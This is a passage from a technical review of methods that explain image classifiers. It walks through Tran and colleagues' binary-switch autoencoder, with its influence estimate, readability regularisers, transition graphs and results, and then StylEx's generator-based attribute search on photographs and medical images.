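$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}$ is the autoencoder's loss, $\mathcal{L}_R$ penalises concepts that are hard to interpret, and $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the negative of the causal influence, so minimising it increases the influence. The first two are averaged over the images. The third is outside the sum because causal influence depends on how outputs vary across the collection and isn't defined for a single image.

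The autoencoder's loss extends the usual one to switches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\log G(x \mid \hat z)] + \frac{\lambda_2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\gamma_i|x)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\pi_{\text{prior}})\big] + \lambda_1\Big[\mathrm{KL}_\beta + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}_{\alpha_i}\Big]$$

Here $G$ is the decoder, $\hat z$ is the set of products and global variants it receives, and $\mathrm{KL}_\beta$ and $\mathrm{KL}_{\alpha_i}$ compare the encoder's distribution over the continuous variables with their prior. The switch penalty makes the same comparison for the switches. If the prior probability that a switch is on is 0.5, the divergence is 1 bit when the encoder is certain of the switch's state and zero when the encoder also gives a probability of 0.5.

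The exact divergence between two folded normals is complicated, so Tran and colleagues use the divergence between the normals before folding. They report no harm to training. This substitute is never smaller than the exact divergence, because folding can make two distributions more alike but never less alike. For example, two normals with means of −2 and 2 and the same spread become identical after folding.

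With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}$ alone, the switches could represent any on/off difference that helps reproduce letters, and the strokes that matter to the classifier could end up in $\beta$. Tran and colleagues found no influential binary concepts when they trained without the influence term.

### Strokes that occur together

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues drew their latent variables independently when they measured influence. Tran and colleagues argue that independence is a poor assumption for useful concepts, which depend on the class and therefore on each other. For example, middle and bottom strokes occur together in every E, so they are correlated in any collection with many Es.

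A made-up collection of four equally common letters shows how much this matters. Each letter has a code of three switches, for the bottom, middle and right strokes: B is 111, C is 100, E is 110 and F is 010. Each code belongs to a single letter, so if the classifier makes no mistakes, knowing the code removes all uncertainty about the output. The switches therefore share all $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information with the output.

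The bottom and middle strokes each appear in three of the four letters, and the right stroke appears in one. If we keep these frequencies but draw the switches independently, the probability of a code is the product of three probabilities, one per switch. For E, which has no right stroke, it is $0.75 \times 0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 42.2\%$.

| Code | Letter | Share in the collection | Share if independent |
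|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | B | 25% | 14.1% |
| 100 | C | 25% | 14.1% |
| 110 | E | 25% | 42.2% |
| 010 | F | 25% | 14.1% |
| 101 | none | 0% | 4.7% |
| 011 | none | 0% | 4.7% |
| 000 | none | 0% | 4.7% |
| 001 | none | 0% | 1.6% |

About 15.6% of the probability falls on four codes that never occur, and E is far too common. If the classifier confidently assigned each of these codes to one of the four classes, the measured influence would be between 1.65 and 1.90 bits, depending on the classes, instead of the true value of 2 bits.

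An underestimate of this size would do little harm, but assuming independence can also overestimate the influence. Suppose two switches always agree in the data, with 00 and 11 each occurring half the time. They can share at most 1 bit with the output. If we treat them as independent, 01 and 10 each get a quarter of the probability. No real image has these codes, so the data fit term doesn't determine what the decoder produces for them. Training could make them decode to two further classes, which would raise the measured influence to 2 bits without increasing the switches' influence on real images. Tran and colleagues saw signs of such a problem when they assumed independence. In some training runs, the estimated mutual information was high, but flipping the switches on the data had little effect.

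Their remedy is to estimate the joint distribution of the switches from the encoded data:

$$p^*(\gamma) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\prod_{i=1}^{M} q(\gamma_i \mid x)$$

The formula multiplies the encoder's probabilities for the separate switches in each image, then averages the products over all images. The switches are independent within one image but not across the collection. If the encoder is certain about every letter in the example, a B contributes only to 111, a C only to 100, and so on. The average gives each of the four real codes a probability of 25% and the other codes 0%.

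The accuracy of the estimate depends on the encoder. If the encoder gives an E the probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the E contributes 0.729 to the code 110 and a total of 0.271 to the seven other codes, including those that no letter has. Early in training, when the encoder's probabilities are still far from 0 and 1, $p^*$ may therefore be little better than the independent version. Tran and colleagues recompute $p^*$ throughout training from the current small batch of images, so a rare combination can also be missing from a batch.

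Information flow still equals mutual information as long as the switches as a group are independent of the variants. The model assumes this independence, which may not hold. For example, if bottom strokes are longer in Es than in Bs, drawing their length independently of the other switches gives some letters unusual strokes. $p^*$ doesn't correct this, because it corrects only for correlations among the switches.

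It also records which switches occur together without modelling why. Tran and colleagues say they don't aim to learn how the concepts depend on each other. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a method for learning these dependencies, which recovered the correct causal graph of four binary variables from computer-generated images of balls and a seesaw.

### Trying every setting of the switches

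With $p^*$ in hand, training estimates the influence as follows:

1. List all $2^M$ settings of the switches.
2. For each setting $s$, draw $N_c$ random values of the concept-specific and global variants from their priors. Decode each into an image and compute the classifier's probabilities for it.
3. Average these probabilities to get $p(y \mid s)$, the distribution of outputs for that setting.
4. Average over settings, weighted by $p^*(s)$, to get the overall distribution $p(y)$.

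The influence is the uncertainty in $p(y)$ minus the average uncertainty that remains once the setting is known:

$$I(\gamma; Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y) + \sum_s p^*(s)\sum_y p(y \mid s)\log_2 p(y \mid s)$$

As in the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, averaging over the remaining variables discourages them from changing the classifier's decision, and here that applies to both kinds of variant. Training for influence also affects the encoder, through $p^*$. If the encoder gave every letter the code 110, only one setting would have weight and the influence would be zero, so the influence term favors different codes for letters that the classifier classifies differently.

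The preprint has two errors in this part that matter to anyone implementing the method. One is in Proposition 1, which equates information flow with mutual information but omits a logarithm. The workshop version by Tran and colleagues omits it too. In the four-letter example, every ratio in the formula is $1/0.25 = 4$, so the printed version gives 4 instead of the correct mutual information, $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The omission doesn't affect training, which doesn't use this formula.

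The other slip could produce wrong influence values. The preprint's equation 6 gives the influence as above, but its Algorithm 1 computes the average from step 3 and then uses the classifier's probabilities for the last image drawn instead. A difference between two single images may come from the variants rather than the switch. Suppose a switch has no effect, and the variants alone decide between E and F, with equal chances. The true influence is zero. But the last image drawn with the switch on and the last one drawn with it off will differ half the time, and each time they do, the algorithm as printed reports 1 bit. On average, it would report half a bit of influence for a switch that has none. The preprint doesn't make clear whether this is only a printing error or was also in the code behind the experiments. An implementation should follow the equation, and it would be sensible to check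 the algorithm in the AAAI version.

The number of settings doubles with each added concept. Suppose training draws 25 images per setting, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did for each value of $\alpha$ in their digit experiment. Three concepts then require 200 images per training step, ten require 25,600 and twenty require about 26 million. At least ten concepts are needed to fully determine the output of a classifier with a thousand equally common classes. So the method suits classifiers with few classes, or explanations that leave much of the output unexplained.

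Listing every setting of the switches takes more computation than drawing a random sample, but it is more accurate and keeps every switch at exactly 0 or 1. The decoder is therefore trained on the settings that the explanation will use. The encoder's probabilities enter the formula directly as weights, so gradients reach the encoder without relaxing the switches to values between 0 and 1.

To increase the influence, training has to find out how a change in the decoder would change the classifier's output. For decoder weights $\theta$ and a generated image $\hat x$, this is

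$$\frac{\partial p(y \mid \hat x)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial p(y \mid \hat x)}{\partial \hat x} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat x}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor on the right is the classifier's gradient with respect to its input pixels, and without it the decoder would get no signal about which pixels to alter. The method therefore can't work with a service that returns only class labels, or one that returns probabilities without gradients, unless someone first approximates the gradients. After training, the method needs only the classifier's outputs, because it makes an explanation by flipping a switch and classifying the result. *OCCAM* (2026) explains image classifiers without gradients. It removes a concept directly from the input image and records how the class scores change, so no decoder has to learn from the classifier.

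### Two regularisers for readability

Influence doesn't depend on which code belongs to which letter. In the four-letter example, there are 1,680 ways to give the letters four different codes, and all of them share 2 bits of information with the output. Most of them would make poor explanations. Suppose C and E swap codes, so that C is 110 and E is 100. Turning off the first switch then changes a C into an F, which removes the bottom stroke and adds a middle one. Turning on the third switch changes a C into a B, which adds two strokes. Neither switch corresponds to a single stroke any more, but the decoder is a neural network and can still learn this arrangement.

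Tran and colleagues leave it to the user to say what makes a concept readable. The user supplies a function that compares the image with the concept on and the same image with it off, and training penalises concepts that score badly. They propose two such regularisers. The first penalises large changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{compact}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{P}\,\big\|\hat x - \hat x^{[i]}\big\|$$

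Here $P$ is the number of pixels, $\hat x$ is the reconstructed image, and $\hat x^{[i]}$ is the image after flipping switch $i$. With the original codes, the three flips available from E each change one stroke. After the swap, C has the central code, and its three flips change five strokes in total, so this penalty favors the original codes. It also discourages an influential switch from controlling irrelevant details too, which the objective of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues doesn't do. If a switch changed the shape of the right stroke as well as adding a middle one, the extra changed pixels would increase the penalty.

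The second regulariser concerns the direction of the change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{directional}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big|\hat x_p - \hat x^{[i]}_p\big| \cdot \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \gamma_i = 1 \text{ and pixel } p \text{ gets brighter} \\ 1 & \text{if } \gamma_i = 0 \text{ and pixel } p \text{ gets darker} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under the second regulariser, turning a concept off may only remove brightness, and turning it on may only add it. Suppose B and C swap codes instead, so that B is 100 and C is 111. Every available flip from E still changes a single stroke, so the first regulariser doesn't distinguish the two assignments. But turning off the second switch now adds a right stroke to the E, and turning on the third removes its middle stroke. These switches stand for the absence of a stroke, and using them would lead to explanations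 such as the letter "has a missing right stroke". The second regulariser rules them out.

Suppose an image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and change is measured by absolute differences. Adding a stroke of 40 white pixels gives a compactness penalty of about 0.05 and no directional penalty. Replacing a whole letter, with 80 pixels removed and 80 added, gives a compactness penalty of about 0.20 and a directional penalty of about 0.10. Both penalties are zero for a switch that changes nothing, so the influence term is needed to make a concept have any effect. Together, the three terms favour the smallest change that alters the class. Dhurandhar and colleagues look for similar changes, called pertinent negatives, but separately for each image, while a switch has to work across the whole collection.

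The regularisers also apply to codes that the rest of the loss does not constrain. Four letters and three switches allow 12 single flips, and six of these end in a code that no letter has. For example, turning on the right switch of a C gives 101. If the encoder is certain about its codes, the data fit never involves 101, and $p^*$ gives it no weight in the influence. Only the regularisers then require the result to look like a C with a few pixels added. Even if the shape resembles nothing in the data, the classifier will still assign it to some class, and the explanation could name that class as a contrast. Adding classes can reduce the problem. With A (011) and D (101) included, only 4 of 18 flips end in an unused code.

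Both regularisers build in assumptions about what concepts are like. The first favours concepts that change a small part of the image or change it only slightly. This suits strokes but works against lighting, overall colour and anything else that affects most of an image. The penalty measures the total change, not the number of pixels changed, so with absolute differences a faint change to 400 pixels can incur the same penalty as a strong change to 40. Classifiers sometimes respond to patterns too faint for people to notice, and this penalty alone wouldn't exclude such patterns.

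The second rests on a narrower assumption, that a concept's presence means bright pixels on a dark background. Tran and colleagues present this as specific to greyscale images. One of their examples of a binary concept, the stripes that distinguish a zebra from a horse, would violate it, because painting stripes on a grey horse makes some pixels brighter and others darker. The assumption also works against on/off concepts for the shape or position of a stroke, since moving a stroke adds bright pixels in one place and removes them in another.

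A user with other data would have to write a different function, which requires knowing roughly what form the concepts take, though not which concepts they are. Some properties don't fit the model under any regulariser. Tran and colleagues mention colour and length, which vary continuously and have no natural "off" state.

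## Results of the on/off model on letters, digits and clothing

Tran and colleagues tested the on/off model on three collections of small greyscale images. From each collection they chose a few classes, trained a classifier to tell them apart, and then looked for binary concepts that explain the classifier.

| Images | Classes | Uncertainty about the class | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | A, B, C, D, E, F | 2.58 bits | 3 |
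| Handwritten digits | 1, 4, 7, 9 | 2 bits | 2 |
| Clothing | T-shirt or top, dress, coat | 1.58 bits | 2 |

The figures in the third column are correct if the classes are equally common. One switch can remove at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so each experiment used the smallest number of switches that could fully determine the classifier's output.

### What the switches did

The three letter switches controlled the bottom stroke, the middle stroke and the right stroke. Each concept's variant changed how its stroke looked, namely the length of the bottom and middle strokes and the shape of the right one. Two of the global variants changed the width and slant of the whole letter. Changing a variant had little effect on the classifier's output. (Anyone who consults the preprint should go by the names of the strokes, because its text and captions disagree about the numbering of the middle and right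 ones.)

To explain an E, the method encodes the image and reads off the switches, which are on for the bottom and middle strokes and off for the right one. It then flips one switch at a time, always starting from the same E, and classifies each result:

1. With the bottom switch off, the decoder draws the letter without its bottom stroke, and the classifier outputs F.
2. With the middle switch off, the output is C.
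3. With the right switch on, the output is B.

Each clause of the explanation comes from a single flip, so the explanation covers only single changes. D doesn't appear in it because turning an E into a D would take two changes, removing the middle stroke and adding the right one.

For the digits, one switch controlled the top stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. The paper's main text doesn't describe the other digit switch or either clothing switch; those results are in appendices. If the two switches give each of the four digits its own code, each digit is one flip away from two others and two flips away from the third. For example, a top stroke might turn a 1 into a 7 and a 4 into a 9, while a left stroke turns a 1 into a 4 and a 7 into a 9. A 9 would then be two flips away from a 1, so an explanation of a 1 would never mention 9.

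The three garments use only three of the four codes, so two of them must differ in both switches. For each of those two, flipping one switch gives the third garment and flipping the other gives an unused code. Depending on which garments get which codes, the explanation of a coat might therefore show what separates it from a dress but not what separates it from a T-shirt.

### From single images to a graph over classes

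An explanation of one E doesn't show whether the bottom stroke matters for Es in general. To find out, Tran and colleagues repeat the intervention on every image and count the results. Let $\hat x$ be the decoder's reconstruction of image $x$, $f$ the classifier, and $X_u$ the set of images whose reconstructions the classifier assigns to class $u$. The transition probability from class $u$ to class $v$, when an intervention sets switch $i$ to $d$, is

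$$w_{u,v}^{do(\gamma_i=d)} = \frac{1}{|X_u|}\sum_{x \in X_u}\mathbb{1}\big[f(\hat x^{\,do(\gamma_i=d)}) = v\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If removing the bottom stroke turns 90 of 100 Es into Fs, the transition probability from E to F is 0.9.

The probabilities for one switch form a graph with a node for each class. A solid arrow from one class to another stands for turning the switch on, a dashed arrow stands for turning it off, and a thicker arrow means a higher probability. In the graph for the bottom stroke, Tran and colleagues read off that the stroke separates E from F and B from A. If every letter has the strokes we would expect, the three graphs together should contain the following transitions:

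| Letter | Flip bottom stroke | Flip middle stroke | Flip right stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | no letter | F |
| B | A | D | E |
| C | no letter | E | D |
| D | no letter | B | C |
| E | F | C | B |
| F | E | no letter | A |

Such a graph is easier to take in than hundreds of separate explanations, and it can be used to check the classifier as a whole. For example, someone who expects the classifier to tell E from F by the bottom stroke can look for the arrow for that stroke. If the arrow is missing, the classifier may rely on something else, or the on/off model may have failed to find the stroke.

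Tran and colleagues also leave transitions with a probability below 0.1 out of their graphs. With six classes, A to F, a graph could show a single arrow from E to F even if nearly 40% of Es turned into A, B, C or D, as long as each of those four letters received less than 10%. These omissions matter because they designed the method so that a switch would take each class to only one other class, and small stray transitions would be evidence that it doesn't.

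A middling probability is also ambiguous, because setting a switch to "on" does nothing to an image in which it is already on. If turning on the bottom switch changes half of all As, the switch may already be on in the other half, which would mean the encoder is inconsistent about As. Or the switch may be off in every A but affect only half of them, which would mean the effect of the stroke is unreliable. Counting only the images whose switch changes would distinguish the two cases.

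### Total transition effect

To compare whole sets of concepts, Tran and colleagues add up the transition probabilities. With $M$ concepts, their total transition effect should be

$$\mathrm{TTE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{u \neq v}\Big[w_{u,v}^{do(\gamma_i=1)} + w_{u,v}^{do(\gamma_i=0)}\Big].$$

The inner sum must leave out the pairs in which $u$ and $v$ are the same class, because those images haven't changed class. The preprint and the workshop version both print the sum over all pairs, which is the same for every set of concepts. Each image still receives some class after an intervention, so the probabilities from any one class add up to 1. With $T$ classes, the sum is therefore $T$ for turning a switch on and $T$ for turning it off, which makes $2T$ (12 for six letters) whatever the switch does. Tran and colleagues report that the effect was small in some training runs and larger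 in others, so they presumably left out the same-class pairs when calculating it.

Suppose a classifier has only the classes E and F, and a single switch for the bottom stroke is on in every E and off in every F. Suppose also that turning the switch off changes 90% of Es into Fs, and turning it on changes 80% of Fs into Es.

| Intervention | E to E | E to F | F to E | F to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
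| Switch on | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Switch off | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle columns add up to a total transition effect of 1.7. If the switch did nothing, they would add up to 0. All four columns add up to 4, twice the number of classes, whether or not the switch has an effect.

In any image, a switch is already on or off, so only one of the two interventions can change anything. Dividing the corrected total transition effect by the number of classes therefore gives the share of images whose class changes when a switch flips, averaged over concepts and classes. In the example, this is $1.7/2 = 85\%$, the average of 90% and 80%. Tran and colleagues argue that this measure is more direct than information flow and easier for users to understand. It also captures the effect of a switch that swaps Es and Fs, whose information flow can be zero even though the switch changes every decision.

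A higher total transition effect can come with a worse explanation. Suppose every transition in the table of letters succeeds every time, and the four flips that lead to no letter leave the output unchanged. Then 14 of the 18 flips change the class, and the total transition effect is $14/3 \approx 4.67$. It could reach its maximum of 6 only if those four flips also changed the class. For example, the classifier would have to label a C without its bottom stroke as some other letter, and this extra contrast class would make the explanation worse.

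### Comparisons over ten runs

Tran and colleagues used the digits to test which parts of the training objective matter. They trained three versions of the model, ten times each. The first estimated influence with $p^*$, the joint distribution of the switches in the data. The second drew the switches independently, and the third had no influence term. They then plotted each run's estimated mutual information against its total transition effect.

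When training drew the switches independently, some runs had high mutual information but a small total transition effect. With $p^*$, the two measures agreed better. Some of this agreement follows from the definitions, because both $p^*$ and the total transition effect depend on how the encoder sets the switches for real images. The agreement is still useful because the total transition effect counts discrete changes of class and so provides no gradient. Training can increase mutual information directly, which makes it a usable substitute when the two measures rise and fall together.

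Without the influence term, the switches had no notable effect on the classifier. However, all three versions included the readability regularisers, which favour switches that do nothing, so the comparison doesn't show what the switches would have learned from fitting the data alone.

Variational sparse coding is an earlier kind of autoencoder that also multiplies on/off variables by continuous ones, but it has no influence term for the classifier. Tran and colleagues turned off the variables it used most for the letter E and concluded that on/off variables alone don't yield useful concepts. This gives some indication of what the influence term adds, but it isn't a clean test, because the results are shown only in pictures and variational sparse coding models usually have many more on/off variables than the two or three used here.

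Tran and colleagues also compared distributions for the variants over ten runs and kept the shifted folded normal. They plot all of these results but give no table of values, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

### Digits that all become 1

To see what the readability regularisers contribute, Tran and colleagues trained the digit model with the regularisers' weight $\lambda_R$ set to 0 and to 1. Without the regularisers, one of the switches replaced a 4, a 7 or a 9 with a 1. An explanation based on that switch would be that an image is a 7 because it has the concept that makes it not a 1. With the regularisers, the model learned the switch for the top stroke, which a 7 has and a 1 lacks.

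Neither tool for measuring influence would reveal the problem with the first switch. In the transition graph, 4, 7 and 9 would each have a single arrow pointing to 1, so the graph would look as tidy as one for a switch that controls a stroke. If the replacement always works, these three arrows alone add 3 to the switch's share of the total transition effect, while a switch that perfectly swaps 1s and 7s and leaves 4s and 9s unchanged adds only 2. So the measure could rank the useless switch above the useful one, and a user would have to look at the decoded images to see this.

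The comparison shows only one concept from each setting, so we can't tell how often training without regularisers produces such replacements. But the result is unsurprising, because with $\lambda_R = 0$ nothing in the loss favours a smaller change over a larger one with the same effect.

### The best four of ten runs

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same classifier can produce different concepts. Tran and colleagues report that the regularisers significantly improved consistency between runs, but they compared only the best four of ten runs. Agreement among these four shows that successful runs tend to produce similar concepts, but not what the other six produced. Someone who trains the model once has about a 40% chance of a run as good as those four. They would need five runs to have more than a 90% chance of getting at least one that good, since $1 - 0.6^5 \approx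 0.92$.

They would also need a way to recognise the good run. Otherwise, they could keep retraining the model until they got concepts they liked. The influence term only partly prevents this. It makes concepts with no effect on the classifier unlikely, but several different sets of concepts may all have an effect. For the skin-lesion classifier that relied on colourful patches, one run might produce a switch for the patch and another a switch for the outline of the lesion. If the classifier responds to both, a doctor who expects it to use outlines could discard the first run as a failure and never learn about the patches.

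Deciding in advance how many runs to do and how to choose among them would reduce this risk. Showing the user the concepts from every run would also reduce it, but the explanation would be longer and the user would have to reconcile the differences.

### Explaining the reconstruction instead of the image

All of these results concern images generated by the decoder. The definition of $X_u$ counts an image as an E if the classifier outputs E for its reconstruction $\hat x$, whatever it outputs for the original $x$. The interventions also start from $\hat x$. Any difference between $\hat x$ and the flipped version therefore comes from the switch and not from flaws in the decoder, but the explanation may not apply to $x$, the image that the user asked about.

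Suppose someone writes an E with a very faint bottom stroke, and the classifier outputs F. The decoder has learned what typical letters look like, so it may draw a normal bottom stroke, and the classifier then outputs E for the reconstruction. The method will explain why the letter is an E, and the transition graph will count the image among the Es, which hides the mistake. Mistakes are often what a user most wants explained, and they are likely to be common among unusual images, which the decoder reproduces worst.

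One can easily check for this by classifying both versions of each image and reporting how often the outputs agree, but the paper's main text doesn't include this figure. If the outputs agreed on 95% of images, the explanations for the other 5% would start from the wrong class.

The classifier can give the same output for the original and the reconstruction for different reasons, so matching outputs don't show that the explanation is correct. For example, a scanner might have left a small speck in the corner of every E in the training data, and the classifier might have learned to output E whenever the speck is present and to use the strokes only when it is absent. Because the speck covers few pixels, the decoder could leave it out with little reconstruction error. The classifier would then output E for the original because of the speck and for the reconstruction because of the strokes, so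 an explanation that lists strokes would be false for the original.

A stricter test would transfer the change to the original image. If $\hat x^{[i]}$ is the reconstruction with switch $i$ flipped, one can classify

$$x + \big(\hat x^{[i]} - \hat x\big).$$

In the example, this removes the bottom stroke but keeps the speck. The classifier would still output E, which contradicts the explanation. The test is imperfect because the reconstructed stroke may not lie exactly over the original, so subtracting it can leave traces. But if the test results often differ from the transition graph, the graph describes the classifier's behaviour better on the decoder's images than on real ones.

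### Familiar concepts and settings chosen by hand

Tran and colleagues point out that their task is harder than telling 3s from 8s, a common test for such methods, because it involves more classes and concepts. The task still suits the method, because the letters A to F and the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 differ mainly in whether a few strokes are present, a kind of difference the model can represent, and all three collections show a single object on a plain background. Tran and colleagues say the method could in principle work wherever someone can train a generative model, but they expect interpretable concepts to be harder to obtain in more complicated domains. They left medical images, text and tables for future work.

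They also set the number of concepts and the loss weights by hand, whereas O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had proposed a procedure for choosing such settings. Changing one weight can greatly affect the result. In the digit experiment, changing $\lambda_R$ from 1 to 0 gave a whole-digit replacement instead of a stroke.

A bad setting of the weights is easy to notice with letters. The researchers knew that an E has a bottom stroke and an F doesn't, so they could see from the pictures whether a switch had captured something sensible. A user who wants to find out what an unfamiliar classifier has learned doesn't know which concepts to expect. If a switch makes a strange change, the user can't tell from the pictures whether the classifier depends on something strange or the weights are wrong.

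The preprint and the workshop version include no user study, so the evidence that the concepts are understandable is that the researchers could name them. That is reasonable evidence for strokes, but it doesn't show that the explanations help anyone predict what the classifier will do. One could test this as Kim and colleagues tested heat maps, by training classifiers whose reliance on a feature is known and asking people to identify it from the explanation. In the abstract of the AAAI version, Tran and colleagues make essentially the same claims as in the preprint's abstract, and mention neither a user study nor a new kind of data.

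## Attributes found with an image generator in photographs and medical images

Photographs are harder to explain than the small greyscale images on which Tran and colleagues tested their switches, because a cat and a dog differ in almost everything and variational autoencoders tend to blur fine detail. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) present StylEx, which uses a more realistic image generator to find "attributes" without labels. These are properties, such as pupil size or glasses, that the generator can increase or decrease. Lang and colleagues describe O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method as the closest in spirit to their own, but note that it works only on small images.

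### A generator that preserves the classifier's output

A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks with opposing objectives. The generator turns a list of numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training rewards the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as real, which discourages blurry images. StylEx uses StyleGAN2, a network of this kind that builds an image in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers called style coordinates, and each coordinate strengthens or weakens one of the features the layer uses to build the image. Earlier research found that a single coordinate often controls a single recognisable property.

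An ordinary StyleGAN2 starts from random numbers and has no connection to any classifier. StylEx adds an encoder $E$, which turns a real image $x$ into a latent vector, and appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to that vector. The style coordinates are computed from the two together, and the generator $G$ produces a reconstruction $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$. Besides the usual adversarial loss and a penalty for differences between $x'$ and $x$, training includes a classifier loss:

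$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

Suppose a classifier gives a 90% probability that a photographed leaf is sick. If it gives 85% for the generator's reconstruction, the loss is about 0.01. If the generator leaves out the leaf's spots and the probability falls to 20%, the loss is about 1.36. This loss addresses a weakness of the on/off model, which can explain a reconstruction that the classifier assigns to a different class from the original. Training with this loss requires the classifier's gradients.

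This objective does not reward a coordinate for influencing the classifier or for changing only a small part of the image. StylEx searches for influential coordinates after training.

### The search, and one face on its way through it

The search, called AttFind, needs only the classifier's outputs. To find attributes that raise the score of a class $y$, it starts with images that the classifier assigns to other classes, and proceeds as follows:

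1. Shift one style coordinate of an image up and then down, generate both images, and record how much the score for $y$ changes.
2. Do this for every coordinate and every image, and average the changes over the images. Discard coordinates that raise the score in both directions.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Set aside the images in which this shift raised the score by more than a threshold, and choose the next coordinate using the rest.

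The search stops when no images remain or the list reaches a chosen length. Because of step 4, the search chooses the second coordinate for images on which the first has little effect, so the two are less likely to be near duplicates.

For example, a classifier might sort faces into young and old. Given a photograph of a man with glasses, the encoder and generator first produce a close copy, and the classifier gives this copy a 30% probability of "young" (the probabilities here are made up). Shifting one coordinate removes the glasses, leaves the rest of the face nearly unchanged, and raises the probability to 45%. The user sees the two faces side by side with their probabilities, but has to recognise what changed, because StylEx doesn't supply the word "glasses".

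In this example the classifier still outputs "old", so glasses are only part of the reason. StylEx can then also change the coordinate that raises the probability most, given the changes already made, and repeat this until the decision flips. In *Explaining in Style*, one leaf needed three changes to switch the classifier's output from sick to healthy, and each change alone had only a small effect.

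When coordinates are tested one at a time, the computation grows in proportion to their number, whereas listing every combination of switches doubles it with each added switch. The search is still large. A later medical version tested 3,904 coordinates in both directions on 1,000 images, which takes about 7.8 million generated images if each shift requires a new one.

### When a shift means "has" or "lacks"

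A style coordinate has no value that means "off". Shifting it makes something larger, darker or more visible, by an amount that depends on the step size. This supports a comparative explanation, such as "with larger pupils, the probability of cat would be lower", but doesn't by itself show that a cat has or lacks a particular feature.

It is fair to call an attribute binary if it can be completely absent and most real images clearly have it or lack it. Glasses meet both conditions, but pupils meet neither, because every cat has them and their size varies continuously. A user can check the second condition without labels by encoding the whole collection and plotting the coordinate's values. If the values form two separate clusters, it is reasonable to say that an image "has" or "lacks" the attribute, but if they form a single broad hump, any cut-off is arbitrary.

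How well a binary description fits also depends on the classifier's response. It loses little if the classifier's output changes mostly as the coordinate crosses the gap between the clusters, but it omits part of what the classifier uses if the output also changes steadily within a cluster. For example, a classifier might respond both to whether a person wears glasses and to how thick the frames are. The on/off model separates these by giving each concept a switch and a variant, whereas StylEx may represent both with one coordinate.

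### How many attributes it takes to change a decision

The researchers tested StylEx on photographs of cats and dogs, wild cats, faces, plant leaves, retinas and 200 species of birds. The retina classifier detects swelling caused by diabetes. For 1,000 random images in each of six tasks, they measured how often changing up to ten attributes together could flip the classifier's decision. They compared StylEx with two alternatives that used an ordinary StyleGAN2. One selected coordinates with AttFind, and the other selected the coordinates whose values differed most between the classes.

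| Classifier | StylEx | Ordinary generator, AttFind | Ordinary generator, largest class difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cats | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

The methods in the last two columns use the same kind of generator, so the difference between their results comes from the search. The difference is very large on faces. Coordinates that differ between the classes can correspond to properties the classifier ignores, like the sky behind an aeroplane.

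Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference on faces, but it was essential for retinas. Without it, the generator turned every retina image into one that the classifier classified as healthy, so the search had no signs of disease to find.

It took 40 attributes to flip 94% of the classifier's decisions between cats and dogs. This is surprisingly many, since one attribute could in principle decide between two classes, though when a cat gets a dog's ears, its eyes, nose and fur still count towards "cat". An explanation with 40 attributes may describe such a classifier accurately, but few people could use it. An explanation of the letter E needs only three parts because each stroke is decisive on its own.

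### What people saw

In one user study, participants saw two animations of the same attribute changing, then chose which of two further animations showed that attribute. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the top six attributes per task, participants were correct 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98% for perceived age, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for leaves. When coordinates were selected by class difference instead, the figures were 78%, 85%, 65% and 91%.

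This test isn't enough, because people can easily recognise an attribute that hardly affects the classifier. Participants recognised both sets of leaf attributes about equally well, but up to ten changes flipped 91% of the classifier's decisions with StylEx's attributes and only 15% with the other set.

Other participants described each change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the attribute with the most influence on perceived age. The descriptions shared at least one word for all but one of the StylEx attributes, but for fewer than half of the attributes selected by class difference. This part covered only faces, cats and dogs, which the researchers chose because they are familiar to most people. The studies show that people can tell the attributes apart and name them, but neither part tested whether the attributes help people predict the classifier's output.

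### Experts and medical images

Attributes are harder to name in retinal images. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight classifiers of eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and asked panels of clinicians, engineers and social scientists to interpret the results. Lang and colleagues shifted each coordinate by four times its standard deviation, and kept it if the shift changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15 in enough images. The required share was usually around 10% of the images in each class, or 20% in one class. They tuned this threshold by hand to leave about ten attributes per classifier.

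Of the 42 attributes that passed the filter, the panels discussed 15 in detail. Because time was limited, one expert per field had selected attributes that were clear, plausible and not redundant. The 15 therefore can't show how often StylEx finds attributes that doctors understand, and the selection would probably have excluded any implausible attribute that the classifier uses. Lang and colleagues also report attributes that visibly changed the images but that the experts couldn't describe or explain.

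| Change in the image | Prediction it favours | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
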